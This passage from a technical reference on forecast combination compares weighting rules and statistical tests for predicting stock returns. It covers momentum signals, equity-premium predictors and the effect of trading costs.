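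Their test on real returns gave much smaller differences. They combined a regression on eleven financial and economic variables with a calendar rule that expects higher returns from November to April. Over 120 monthly forecasts of S&P 500 returns from 1996 to 2005, the mean squared error was 19.84 for Kalman weights, 20.04 for the calendar rule alone and 20.55 for equal weights. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting even the 3.5 percent gain over equal weights would take about 180 forecasts, and detecting the 1 percent gain over the calendar rule would take far more. In *Forecast Accuracy and Economic Gains from Bayesian Model Averaging Using Time-Varying Weights*, Hoogerheide, Kleijn and colleagues also found that weights that change over time did best on financial and macroeconomic series. Three of them had worked on the earlier study, so the two findings are not fully independent.

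### The worked totals side by side

This table collects the squared errors from the eight-period example, ordered by the total. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Rule | Weight on momentum, period 5 | Periods 1 to 4 | Period 5 | Periods 6 to 8 | All eight periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside predictor alone | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 2.69 | 5.06 | 0.69 | 8.44 |
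| Fixed share, share 0.1 | 0.71 | 2.52 | 7.70 | 2.20 | 12.41 |
| Dynamic model averaging, factor 0.9 | 0.71 | 2.52 | 7.76 | 2.76 | 13.03 |
| Bayesian averaging, error variance 1 | 0.75 | 2.49 | 8.34 | 2.88 | 13.71 |
| Kalman filter, drift variance 0.05 | 0.82 | 2.46 | 9.23 | 2.40 | 14.10 |
| Momentum alone | 1.00 | 1.75 | 12.25 | 0.75 | 14.75 |
| Leader so far | 1.00 | 1.75 | 12.25 | 3.00 | 17.00 |

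After four periods, the ranking of the rules is almost the reverse of the final ranking. Momentum was the more accurate forecast during the trend, so the rules that moved furthest towards it had the smallest errors. These rules had the most weight on momentum at the reversal, where a rule with weight $w$ on momentum has a squared error of $(1+2.5w)^2$.

The final ranking therefore depends on one observation. If the outcome in period 5 had been 2, continuing the earlier pattern, momentum's squared error would have been 0.25 and the outside predictor's 9.00. Eight periods with one reversal can show how a rule reacts, but not how often reversals happen. Which rule is best over time depends on that frequency.

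### Designing the test

A fair test repeats what the forecaster would have done at the time:

1. Decide which release of the outcome counts, the first published figure or a revised one.
2. For each forecast origin, collect the data as they stood on that date. Ravazzolo and colleagues lagged inflation, industrial production and the money supply by two months to allow for publication delays, and financial variables by one month. Lags do not deal with revisions, which require the figures as first published.
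3. Divide the history into stretches for fitting the models, for setting weights and tuning, and for testing. In the S&P 500 study these stretches were 15, 5 and 10 years long.
4. At each origin in the test stretch, refit the models and weights, and store the forecast before looking at the outcome.
5. Compute the out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the method's total squared error divided by the benchmark's.

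The forecaster should test the forecast on the last stretch of data only once. If a poor result leads them to change the forgetting factor and test again, the test data have become tuning data.

Refitting can use an expanding window, which keeps all past data, or a rolling window, which drops the oldest observation as each new one arrives. A rolling window eventually excludes all data from an old regime but has more estimation error. With two coefficients, estimation error adds about 1.7 percent to the error variance for a 120-month window and 0.4 percent for 480 months. Most return predictors reduce error variance by less than the difference, so an expanding window is the safer default for returns.

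A weak benchmark can make any method look good. Ravazzolo and colleagues report a mean squared error of 40.96 for a random walk, about twice that of every other forecast. The random walk uses last month's return as the forecast, so its error includes the variance of both that return and the next one. The market's volatility over the period implies a return variance of about 20.4. The Kalman weights reduced the error by about 50 percent relative to the random walk, but by only about 2.5 percent relative to that variance. A forecaster with a momentum signal should compare every combination with momentum alone, equal weights and the historical mean.

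### Comparing two forecasts

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test of equal accuracy in 1995. The test uses the difference in loss for each period, $d_t = e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2$. The statistic is calculated from $d_t$ as in the encompassing test, including the adjustments for longer horizons. A value far from zero in either direction is evidence that one forecast is more accurate. Harvey and colleagues found that the variance estimate can be negative in this test too.

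In the worked example, momentum's total loss is 6.75 higher than the outside predictor's, but the test statistic is only 0.57, against a 5 percent critical value of 2.36. Without period 5, when momentum failed, the statistic would be −6.0, strongly in favour of momentum. At the end of period 4 it was −3.0, enough to favour momentum in a one-sided test (critical value 2.35). The test assumes that the average difference in loss is stable, so a method that is significantly better can still do worse after a change in regime.

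Like the encompassing test, this test must be modified when one model contains the other. Suppose the larger model adds an interest rate with no predictive power to a momentum regression. With a return variance of 100 and 240 months of data, estimating the extra slope adds about 0.42 to the larger model's expected squared error, so the expected difference in loss between the models is not zero.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, add back this noise, which they measure by the squared gap between the two forecasts:

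$$f_t = e_{1t}^2 - \left[e_{2t}^2 - (\hat y_{1t} - \hat y_{2t})^2\right],$$

where model 1 is the smaller one. The forecaster regresses $f_t$ on a constant and rejects equal accuracy at the 5 percent level if the t-statistic is above 1.645. The mean of $f_t$ is twice the mean of the product in the encompassing test. In 48 sets of simulations, the adjusted test at a nominal 10 percent level rejected a true hypothesis between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The unadjusted test typically did so less than 1 percent of the time, so it would miss many useful predictors. Clark and West have no formal proof that the normal critical values are safe. They base the claim on 400 sets of computed critical values, nearly all of which agree with it.

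A rejection means that the extra predictor contains information, but the larger model may still forecast worse. Suppose the interest rate would cut the squared error by 0.30 if its slope were known, but estimating the slope adds 0.42. With enough test data, the Clark–West test will detect the 0.30, even though the larger model's forecasts are worse by 0.12. Anyone choosing a model should therefore also compare the unadjusted errors. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish two approaches, which suit testing a predictor for information and choosing a model, respectively. Kenneth West's approach tests the models as they would be with their true coefficients, while that of Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White tests the forecasts as actually made, including the estimation error.

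Models can also overlap without one containing the other. If a forecaster compares momentum plus an interest rate with momentum plus volatility, and neither outside predictor matters, both models reduce to momentum alone. The difference in loss and its variance then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio is unreliable. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, solve this by adding a small random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, so the forecaster does not need to check first whether the models overlap.

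### Comparing many methods

Trying many methods makes it likely that one will look good by luck. If 20 useless methods are independent and the forecaster tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares this to a newsletter scam. A sender tells half the readers that the market will rise and half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the readers who got the right prediction. If the sender starts with 1,024 readers, one will have seen ten correct predictions in a row after ten weeks.

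White's reality check tests whether the best method beats the benchmark after allowing for the search:

1. For each method, compute its average gain over the benchmark, and record the largest gain.
2. Resample the test periods in blocks of random length, which preserves the short-run dependence between periods.
3. In each resample, compute every method's average gain minus its gain in the original data, and record the largest.
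4. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this maximum exceeds the original one.

The procedure requires the results of every method tried, including each setting in a tuning grid and, ideally, the methods that other researchers tried on the same data, but the models do not need to be refitted. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, by Sullivan, Timmermann and White, applies it to trading rules, of which momentum rules are a common kind. The paper expands a set of 26 rules from an earlier study and tests the larger set on 100 years of daily Dow Jones data. Including very poor methods makes it harder for a good one to pass, because the test treats each method as if it were as good as the benchmark.

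The model confidence set suits a forecaster without a natural benchmark. In *The Model Confidence Set*, Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) first test whether all the methods are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, they remove the worst method and test again, until a test does not reject. In large samples, the remaining methods include the best one with at least the chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The set is usually larger when the data are less informative. On the eight worked periods, the procedure would probably remove no methods.

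One of their examples resembles the momentum problem. They compared 25 regressions for the US federal funds rate from 1979 to 2006, using past values of the rate, inflation and several measures of economic activity. Every regression left in the set included the previous interest rate, but the test could not distinguish between the measures of activity. They judged the regressions by their fit to past data, not by their forecasts.

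Software for the procedure should use the range statistic, the largest standardised difference between any two methods. Hansen, Nason and Lunde report in a 2014 correction that a programming error had paired the wrong statistic with the rule for removing methods in some of the original results, including those on inflation forecasts.

### Weighting by the payoff

A forecaster may care about something other than squared error, such as trading profit. Suppose a trader in the worked example buys one unit when the forecast is positive and sells one short when it is negative. Equal weights, fixed share, dynamic model averaging, Bayesian averaging, the Kalman filter and momentum alone all earn 8, although their squared errors range from 8.44 to 14.75. They earn the same because all six forecast the wrong sign only in period 5. The outside predictor earns 11.

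The alternative is to let the weights change over time according to past payoffs, favouring models whose forecasts would have led to better portfolios. Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo (2014), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice under Decision-Based Model Combinations*, did this for an investor choosing between US stocks and a risk-free asset, with one regression for each of a standard set of predictors. Their combination had an out-of-sample R² of 2.32 percent, compared with 0.39 percent for Bayesian averaging. They also calculated the guaranteed return that the investor would accept in exchange for each strategy. Compared with using the historical mean, this return was 0.94 percentage points a year higher for the payoff-based weights, 0.05 points lower for Bayesian averaging, and only about 0.02 points higher for equal weights.

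The payoff criterion may not explain all of the improvement, because the method, unlike Bayesian averaging, also lets the weights change and allows for every model being wrong. Letting each model's coefficients and volatility vary raised the gain from 0.94 to 2.49 points.

The payoff should also include trading costs. In Ravazzolo and colleagues' study, Kalman weights gave a moderately cautious investor a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.17, compared with 0.12 for holding stocks. With a cost of 1 percent on each trade, the Kalman ratio fell to 0.07. Errors in one direction may also do more harm than errors in the other, as when an electricity shortage is worse than a surplus. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that the optimal weights then depend on how unequal the losses are and how skewed the errors are.

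### Signs of failure in use

Once the combination is running, the forecaster should keep the equal-weight forecast alongside it and watch for these problems:

- A weight stays at 0 or 1. The forecast may duplicate another, in which case the two belong in one group. If all the forecasts share a bias, the combination needs an intercept. With a long record, a limited negative weight may help. In an expert rule, the remedy is a small fixed share.
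- The weights swing. For the pair of return forecasts, a weight estimated from 60 months has a standard error of about 0.75, so even large swings are mostly noise. The responses are to shrink the weights towards equality, use a longer window or a lower learning rate, and average near-duplicates first.
- The combined errors are autocorrelated. With 100 errors, a correlation above about 0.2 between consecutive errors is unlikely to be chance. For forecasts several periods ahead, some autocorrelation is normal because the errors overlap. Otherwise a model is probably missing a trend or reacting too slowly, and the forecaster can refit it, add a faster momentum signal, or correct the average by part of its last error.

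Checking a standard test every month raises the chance of at least one false rejection. For a test at the 5 percent level, ten equally spaced checks raise it to about 19 percent. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives a method that stays valid however often the forecaster checks. It produces a confidence band for the average difference in score up to each date, and the whole sequence of bands covers the true differences with the stated probability. The paper uses the method to compare baseball forecasts from FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds.

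Forecasters can use the same method to decide when to switch forecasts. *e-Values for Real-Time Residential Electricity Demand Forecast Model Selection* (2024) compares household demand forecasts by their absolute errors in watts and treats one as better once the whole band lies on one side of zero. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the model confidence set in the same way, for comparing more than two methods. The bands are wider than an ordinary confidence interval at any one date, so a forecaster of monthly returns may wait decades for a clear result. In that case, it makes more sense to return to equal weights when one of the signs above appears than to wait for statistical proof.

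## When combining has beaten a single model

The claim that combining beats a single model can refer to three different comparisons. The single model may be:

- the average component, meaning the mean squared error of the individual forecasts
- the component that a forecaster would have chosen in advance, for example because it had the best record
- the component that turned out to be best in hindsight

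On the worked data, combining the two forecasts with equal weights gives a total squared error of 8.44. This is lower than the forecasts' average of 11.38 and the 17.00 from always following the leader, but higher than the 8.00 from the outside predictor alone, which was the better forecast in hindsight.

When the weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to one, a combination's squared error is never higher than the average of its components' squared errors under the same weights, because the disagreement between the forecasts is subtracted from that average. Beating the average therefore shows only that the forecasts differed. The fairest comparison is with the component chosen in advance, because the forecaster could have used it. Losing to the component that turned out best is no argument against combining, since nobody knew which one it would be, but beating it is strong evidence for combining.

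Most studies of stock returns compare the combination with the historical mean rather than with any of these benchmarks. That comparison tests whether the forecast contains any information about returns, but a combination can pass it even if momentum alone would have done better.

### Economic variables and the equity premium

In 2008, Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested the best-known economic predictors of the equity premium one at a time. Many fit past data well, but their forecasts did not consistently beat the historical mean. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-tested the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones with data through 2021. More than a third of the newer variables no longer had predictive power even in-sample. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample, leaving fewer than ten of the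 29.

In *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction* (2010), Rapach, Strauss and Zhou responded to the 2008 result by averaging the forecasts of single-variable regressions. They argued that the regressions fail individually because nobody knows the right model and because the relations are unstable. The regressions used quarterly data, and the forecasts started in 1965. The average beat the historical mean by a statistically and economically significant margin. It also beat the typical single regression, since most of those failed to beat the mean.

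An average of several forecasts can beat the historical mean even when each forecast alone does worse than the mean. Suppose a return has an unpredictable part with a variance of 100 and a predictable part with a variance of 1. The historical mean misses the predictable part, so its error variance is 101. Each of thirteen regressions estimates the predictable part with an error variance of 2, so its total error variance is 102, worse than the mean's. If the thirteen estimation errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average has a variance of 0.71. The combined forecast then has a total error variance of 100.71 and an out-of-sample R² of 0.29 percent.

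If that correlation is 0.8, the average has an error variance of 1.63 and an out-of-sample R² of −0.62 percent, although each regression is as accurate as before. The combination beats the mean only when the correlation is below about 0.46.

Something like this may have happened in real data. In *Predicting the Equity Premium with Combination Forecasts*, Denk and Löffler (2024) tested forecast combinations, penalized regression (which shrinks the coefficients), and methods that compress the predictors into a few factors. They found no evidence that any of these methods could predict the US equity premium in recent decades. They name rising correlation between the individual forecast errors as an important reason for the decline in combinations' performance.

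Faria and Verona (2024), in *Forecast combination in the frequency domain*, combine forecasts in a way that allows for predictors that work at some frequencies and not others, such as over long cycles but not from month to month. Their forecasts of the equity premium and US GDP growth were markedly more accurate than those from a standard combination, but this doesn't show whether either combination beat the best single predictor.

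### Adding technical indicators

Neely, Rapach and colleagues ran the closest test of the problem in this reference, combining economic variables with fourteen technical indicators: six from moving averages, two from momentum over 9 and 12 months, and six from trading volume. They compressed the indicators and the economic variables into a few principal components and used these in one regression.

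In *Out-of-Sample Predictability of the Equity Risk Premium*, De Almeida, Fuertes and Hotta (2025) repeated a version of that test and added a new method. They forecast the monthly premium on the S&P 500 from January 1966 to December 2017, using twelve economic variables and the same fourteen signals. They re-estimated every model each month on all data since December 1950.

In their method, the technical signals change the slope on each economic variable instead of producing a forecast of their own. The state $A_t$ is 1 if at least $p$ of the fourteen signals agree, and otherwise 0. Each economic variable $x_t$ then enters a regression with a separate slope in each state:

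$$r_{t+1} = a_0 + a_1A_t + b_0x_t + b_1x_tA_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The version in the table below has a single intercept, so $a_1$ is zero. At each forecast origin, the method uses the $p$ that fits past data best and averages the forecasts of all the regressions equally. The state stands in for whether the economy is in recession, because the official dates come too late to be useful. The dating committee announced the December 2007 peak eleven months later and the June 2009 trough fifteen months later.

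The table gives out-of-sample R² in percent, always against the historical mean.

| Forecast | 1966–2017 | 1976–2017 | 2000–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, one economic variable per regression | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Equal weights, three economic variables per regression | 1.72 | 0.19 | negative |
| State-dependent, one economic variable per regression | 1.46 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| State-dependent, three economic variables per regression | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
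| Principal components, economic variables only | negative | negative | negative |
| Principal components, technical signals only | 0.53 | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Principal components, both | 1.21 | negative | 1.72 |

The state-dependent combination did better than the matching linear one in every period, which is evidence that technical signals add something to the economic variables. The last two rows provide less clear evidence that economic variables add something to technical signals. Adding them raised the R² from 0.53 to 1.21 percent over the full period and raised it slightly after 2000, but turned a small gain into a loss in the period from 1976. The gain from using both sets came from recessions, when the R² was 10.36 percent. In expansions, the forecast did worse than the mean.

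The three periods overlap, so they are not separate confirmations. If the historical mean's squared error was about the same throughout, roughly 60 to 90 percent of the full-period gain of the four equal-weight combinations came from 1966 to 1975. Those ten of the 52 years include the oil shock and the deep recession of the mid-1970s. A forecaster who started in 1976 would have seen gains of less than 1 percent.

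De Almeida and colleagues report that most of the single regressions had a negative R², but they do not list them. The combinations therefore beat the typical regression, but we can't tell whether they beat the best one. Two popular ways of combining decision trees also did poorly. Gradient boosting lost to the historical mean in all six versions over the full period, and a random forest beat the mean in two of six.

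Hull, Qiao and Bakosova (2019), in *Return Predictability and Market-Timing*, put momentum into a regression with fourteen other predictors, including inflation, credit spreads, housing starts and shipping prices. They measured momentum as the past month's return on the S&P 500. They weighted each month of data 0.99 times as much as the month after it and used a stepwise search to keep only the useful variables, typically five to seven at a time. They used the economic data as first published. The strategy held between 0 and 150 percent of the portfolio in stocks, depending on the forecast.

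From 2003 to 2017 the strategy returned 16.6 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for holding the S&P 500, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.92, compared with 0.46. Its largest loss from a peak was 20 percent, compared with 55 percent for the index. Splitting the portfolio equally between this strategy and an earlier six-month model gave a slightly lower return of 15 percent but reduced the largest loss to 14 percent, because the two models tended to fail at different times. These are good results for an investor, but they compare the strategy with the market, so they don't show what the fourteen other predictors added to momentum. The researchers also worked for investment firms that use such models.

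### The best case and the usual case

Feng and colleagues report the largest one-month out-of-sample R² among these studies, 5.41 percent, using shrinkage between equal and estimated weights. This is the best result from eight ways of splitting the data into training and validation periods. The table shows the others, along with a longer test that ends in December 2024 and uses 29 predictors instead of 13.

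| Test period | Months | Splits tried | Lowest R² (%) | Median R² (%) | Highest R² (%) | Equal weights, R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to August 2019 | 152 | 8 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 5.41 | −0.27 |
| January 2007 to December 2024 | 216 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 2.07 | −0.43 |

The 5.41 percent depends heavily on how the data were split. It came from 12 months of training and 120 of validation, with the first 54 months of data reserved for fitting the regressions. Reserving 42 months instead, with the same training and validation lengths, gives 1.17 percent. In the Clark–West test against the historical mean, the p-value was 0.06 for the best split and between 0.17 and 0.25 for the other seven. In the longer test, all nine splits had p-values of at least 0.14.

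Still, every split gave a positive R², which is encouraging for a method that blends two combinations whose own R² values were negative. By the earlier rule of thumb, the median gain of 1.15 percent would take about 540 months to detect reliably, so a lack of significance over 152 months is weak evidence against it. The longer test added both more recent data and more predictors, so the drop isn't clean evidence that the gain has faded.

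Feng and colleagues also report each predictor on its own, so all three comparisons with a single model are possible. The "chosen in advance" row uses the predictor that fit best in the reserved months.

| One-month forecast, R² (%) | 54 months reserved | 42 months reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the thirteen single predictors | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Single predictor chosen in advance | −2.51 (book-to-market ratio) | −0.59 (volatility) |
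| Best single predictor in hindsight (dividend-price ratio) | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Equal weights | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Shrinkage, range over the splits | 0.83 to 5.41 | 1.12 to 1.74 |

Equal weights beat the average component and the component chosen in advance, but not the dividend-price ratio. Shrinkage appears to beat all of them, but the single-predictor scores seem to cover a longer period than the combination scores. The single-predictor scores change with the number of reserved months, so they must include forecasts from before 2007, whereas the equal-weight score is the same in both columns. This difference in dates could easily explain shrinkage's narrow win over the dividend-price ratio in the weaker splits.

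At longer horizons, equal weights had a higher R² than any single predictor. At 12 months, R² was 16.8 percent for equal weights and 6.5 percent for the dividend-price ratio, the best of the thirteen predictors. At 24 months, it was 35.5 percent for equal weights and 8.9 percent for the best predictor, the term spread (the long-term bond yield minus the Treasury bill rate). The dates alone probably do not explain gaps this large, but the test contains only about twelve separate years.

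Equal weights scored −0.27 percent here at one month and 0.66 percent in the 2000 to 2017 test by de Almeida and colleagues. The two tests cover different dates, and the regressions of Feng and colleagues use data only from 1996, while those of de Almeida and colleagues go back to 1950. With so little predictability, the extra estimation noise from a short history can explain a difference that large.

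### Competitions, surveys and other forecasts

Outside finance, the best-known evidence comes from forecasting competitions, in which many methods forecast the same series. The M3 competition, which Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000, covered 3,003 series. One entry, the plain average of three versions of exponential smoothing, was more accurate on average than its components. Alex Koning and co-authors later found that this combination beat two of its three components only slightly more than half the time.

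Those findings are compatible, because a combination can beat a single model by avoiding large errors. On the worked data, the equal-weight combination has a smaller error than momentum in only three of eight periods, with one tie. Its total squared error is still 43 percent lower, because it halves the miss at the reversal. The benefit of combining may therefore be large for a forecaster who cares about bad periods but almost zero for one who cares about the typical period.

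In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, with an average percentage error close to 10 percent lower than a plain average of three smoothing methods. The runner-up was a combination whose weights came from a machine-learning algorithm. The algorithm could learn these weights because it was trained on thousands of series, which a forecaster with a single return series does not have.

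Stock and Watson's study of output growth compared forecasts with an autoregression, which resembles a momentum signal because it forecasts growth from its own past. The data ran from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. On average, forecasts from individual predictors were worse than the autoregression, but combinations of them often beat it. A momentum forecaster needs this kind of comparison, although quarterly output growth is far more predictable from its own past than monthly returns are.

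Studies of survey forecasts usually compare one combination with another. In 2013, Véronique Genre and co-authors applied many weighting schemes to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the plain average for GDP growth and unemployment. The evidence for inflation was stronger, but after applying White's reality check, they doubted that the gains would last. The gains Radchenko and colleagues found in the same survey are also measured against the plain average.

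In their 2025 oil-price test, Luo and colleagues report a 40 percent cut in error relative to equal weights, so this too is mainly a comparison between combinations. A poor component can make the equal-weight forecast worse without affecting the best component, and the reasons to doubt the test's design still apply.

Equal-weight averages have a mixed record against the component that proved best in hindsight, even where forecasting is easier. They beat it for French electricity demand and for US inflation one quarter ahead, but did worse for Slovak electricity demand and for US inflation a year ahead. In the steel mill, averaging 17 models was no better than using the best existing model once there was plenty of data.

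### Where a single model won

Selection wins when one forecast is much better than the others, or when the others are close to noisy copies of it. Suppose two return forecasts add errors with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ to the unpredictable part of the return, with a correlation of $c$ between them. Equal weights add

$$\tfrac14\left(v_1+v_2+2c\sqrt{v_1v_2}\right).$$

If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors, their equal-weight average has a larger error variance than the better forecast only when the worse forecast's error variance, $v_2$, is more than three times the better one's, $v_1$. At a correlation of 0.8, a ratio of 1.23 is enough. Momentum signals with similar windows can easily be that correlated, so choosing one good window may beat averaging several. The gain from adding an external predictor is more robust because its errors are more likely to be independent of the momentum forecast's.

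The forecaster also has to know which forecast is better. Suppose the unpredictable part of the outcome has a variance of 100, and the two forecasts add uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4. Equal weights add 1.25, so a forecaster who knows which forecast is better does better using it alone, which adds only 1.00. But after twenty years of monthly data, the better forecast has the lower total squared error with a probability of only about 0.85. Choosing the forecast with the lower past error then adds 1.45 on average, which is worse than equal weights. This method beats equal weights only after about 36 years.

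This calculation fits the GDP forecasts of Ballarin and colleagues, where relying on the network with the best record often worked because the networks differed so much in accuracy. In the 2011 futures test, each outside predictor also did better alone than in the model that merged it with momentum.

A single model can also win because it has a form that no average of the components can reproduce. Brou and Luger give an example in which one variable determines the direction of the return and another determines its size:

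$$R_t = \mathrm{sign}(X_{1,t-1})\,|X_{2,t-1}|,$$

where the two predictors are independent and standard normal. A model with the right form predicts the return perfectly. The best linear regression on both variables uses only $X_1$, with a slope of $2/\pi$, and has a squared error of 0.595, against 1 for a forecast of zero. Averaging the two one-predictor regressions halves that slope and raises the error to 0.696.

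A volatility measure may well act like $X_2$ in this example, since it forecasts the size of a move better than its direction. If so, combining its return forecast with a momentum forecast would waste its information. The measure would be more useful in the model that sets the slope on momentum or the probability of a reversal, where Christensen and colleagues and de Almeida and colleagues use their outside information.

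### Published predictors and signals that fade

Studies of combination mostly use predictors from successful papers, so the luck that made a predictor look good in the original paper can also make it look good in their tests. In a regression with $n$ observations and a small R², the R² is roughly the squared t-statistic divided by $n$. Suppose a useless predictor is published only if its t-statistic exceeds 1.96 in either direction. Among published useless predictors, the average squared t-statistic is then about 5.6. With forty years of monthly data, this gives an in-sample R² of about 1.2 percent, as large as many of the gains above.

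Testing out of sample only partly removes this bias. Hull and colleagues started their test in 2003, but they took the idea of using momentum from a 2012 paper and the shipping index from a 2011 paper, so an investor in 2003 could not have assembled their list of predictors. They acknowledge that combining known predictors is bound to fit well in-sample, which is why they concentrate on out-of-sample results. But their out-of-sample period overlaps with the years in which other researchers found that the predictors worked.

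The strictest test starts after both the predictors and the combination method have been published. The 2007 to 2024 test comes fairly close to this for the equal-weight method that Rapach and colleagues published in 2010. Both that test and theirs run one regression per predictor and average the forecasts with equal weights. From 2007 to 2024, the R² was −0.43 percent at one month, 2.9 percent at three months and 7.3 percent at six. The three-month figure is the relevant one because their own test was quarterly. Its p-value was 0.10, which suggests that the method may still work at that horizon.

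The update by Goyal and colleagues is more pessimistic about the individual predictors. More than a third of the newer variables lost in-sample significance, even though the samples include the years in which the original researchers discovered them, which should favour the variables. The later data must therefore have been weak enough to cancel the early evidence. In an earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov used data to 2020 and called overall predictive performance "disappointing", although a handful of variables still did reasonably well. They also wanted each variable's coefficient to be similar in both halves of the sample, without a change of sign, which is a useful check before adding a predictor.

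A signal may fade because it was luck from the start, in which case nothing will bring it back. Traders may have learned about it and bought early, which moves prices before the predicted return can occur. Or the economy may have changed, and the relation could come back. The evidence on the equity premium does not separate these explanations well. The predictors chosen by Hull and colleagues show how quickly usefulness can change. Their search used commodity prices until 2009, shipping prices until 2013, credit spreads and loan delinquencies only in the first half of the sample, and surveys of banks and manufacturers only in the second.

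Combining protects against the failure of one signal much better than against the failure of all of them. If one of thirteen equally weighted forecasts becomes wrong by a percentage point, the combined forecast moves by 0.08 points. If all thirteen lose their information, the average has none either, and no weighting rule can help. Rising correlation, as Denk and Löffler describe it, is a step towards that second case. A practical precaution is to include the historical mean as one of the forecasts, so that an adaptive rule can move towards it when the predictors stop working.

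### Gains after trading costs

A small improvement in squared error can be worth a lot to an investor or nothing, depending on how much trading it requires. In the test by Feng and colleagues, equal weights had a negative R² at one month but raised an investor's risk-adjusted return by 1.96 percentage points a year compared with using the historical mean. Holding stocks gained 0.90 points. The shrinkage method gained between 2.2 and 6.8 points, and its Sharpe ratio was between 0.72 and 0.99 after trading costs of 0.5 percent. Over a test of under thirteen years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.28, so most of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

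De Almeida and colleagues found a gain of 3.32 points a year for their state-dependent combination and 2.64 points for the linear combination, both with three variables per regression. Their formula for the investor's wealth includes no trading costs. The break-even cost is the annual gain divided by the annual turnover, the share of the portfolio that the investor trades in a year. If the state-dependent combination required trading an extra 100 percent of the portfolio each year, its extra gain of 0.68 points would cover any trading cost below 0.68 percent of the amount traded.

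Their state variable probably adds less turnover than that. With a threshold of ten signals, the state changed in 6 percent of months. Even if the investor moved the whole portfolio at every change, the extra turnover would be about 72 percent a year, and a trading cost of 0.5 percent would reduce the annual return by 0.36 percentage points. This estimate excludes the trading caused by movements in the economic variables, which both versions share.

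Faster rules are more exposed to trading costs, as the time-varying weights of Ravazzolo and colleagues were. A momentum forecaster who adds an outside predictor should therefore compute turnover both for the combination and for momentum alone. If the outside forecast often opposes the trend, the two signals partly cancel and positions shrink, which can lower costs. If the outside forecast changes sign every few weeks, it can raise costs by more than the improvement in the forecast is worth.
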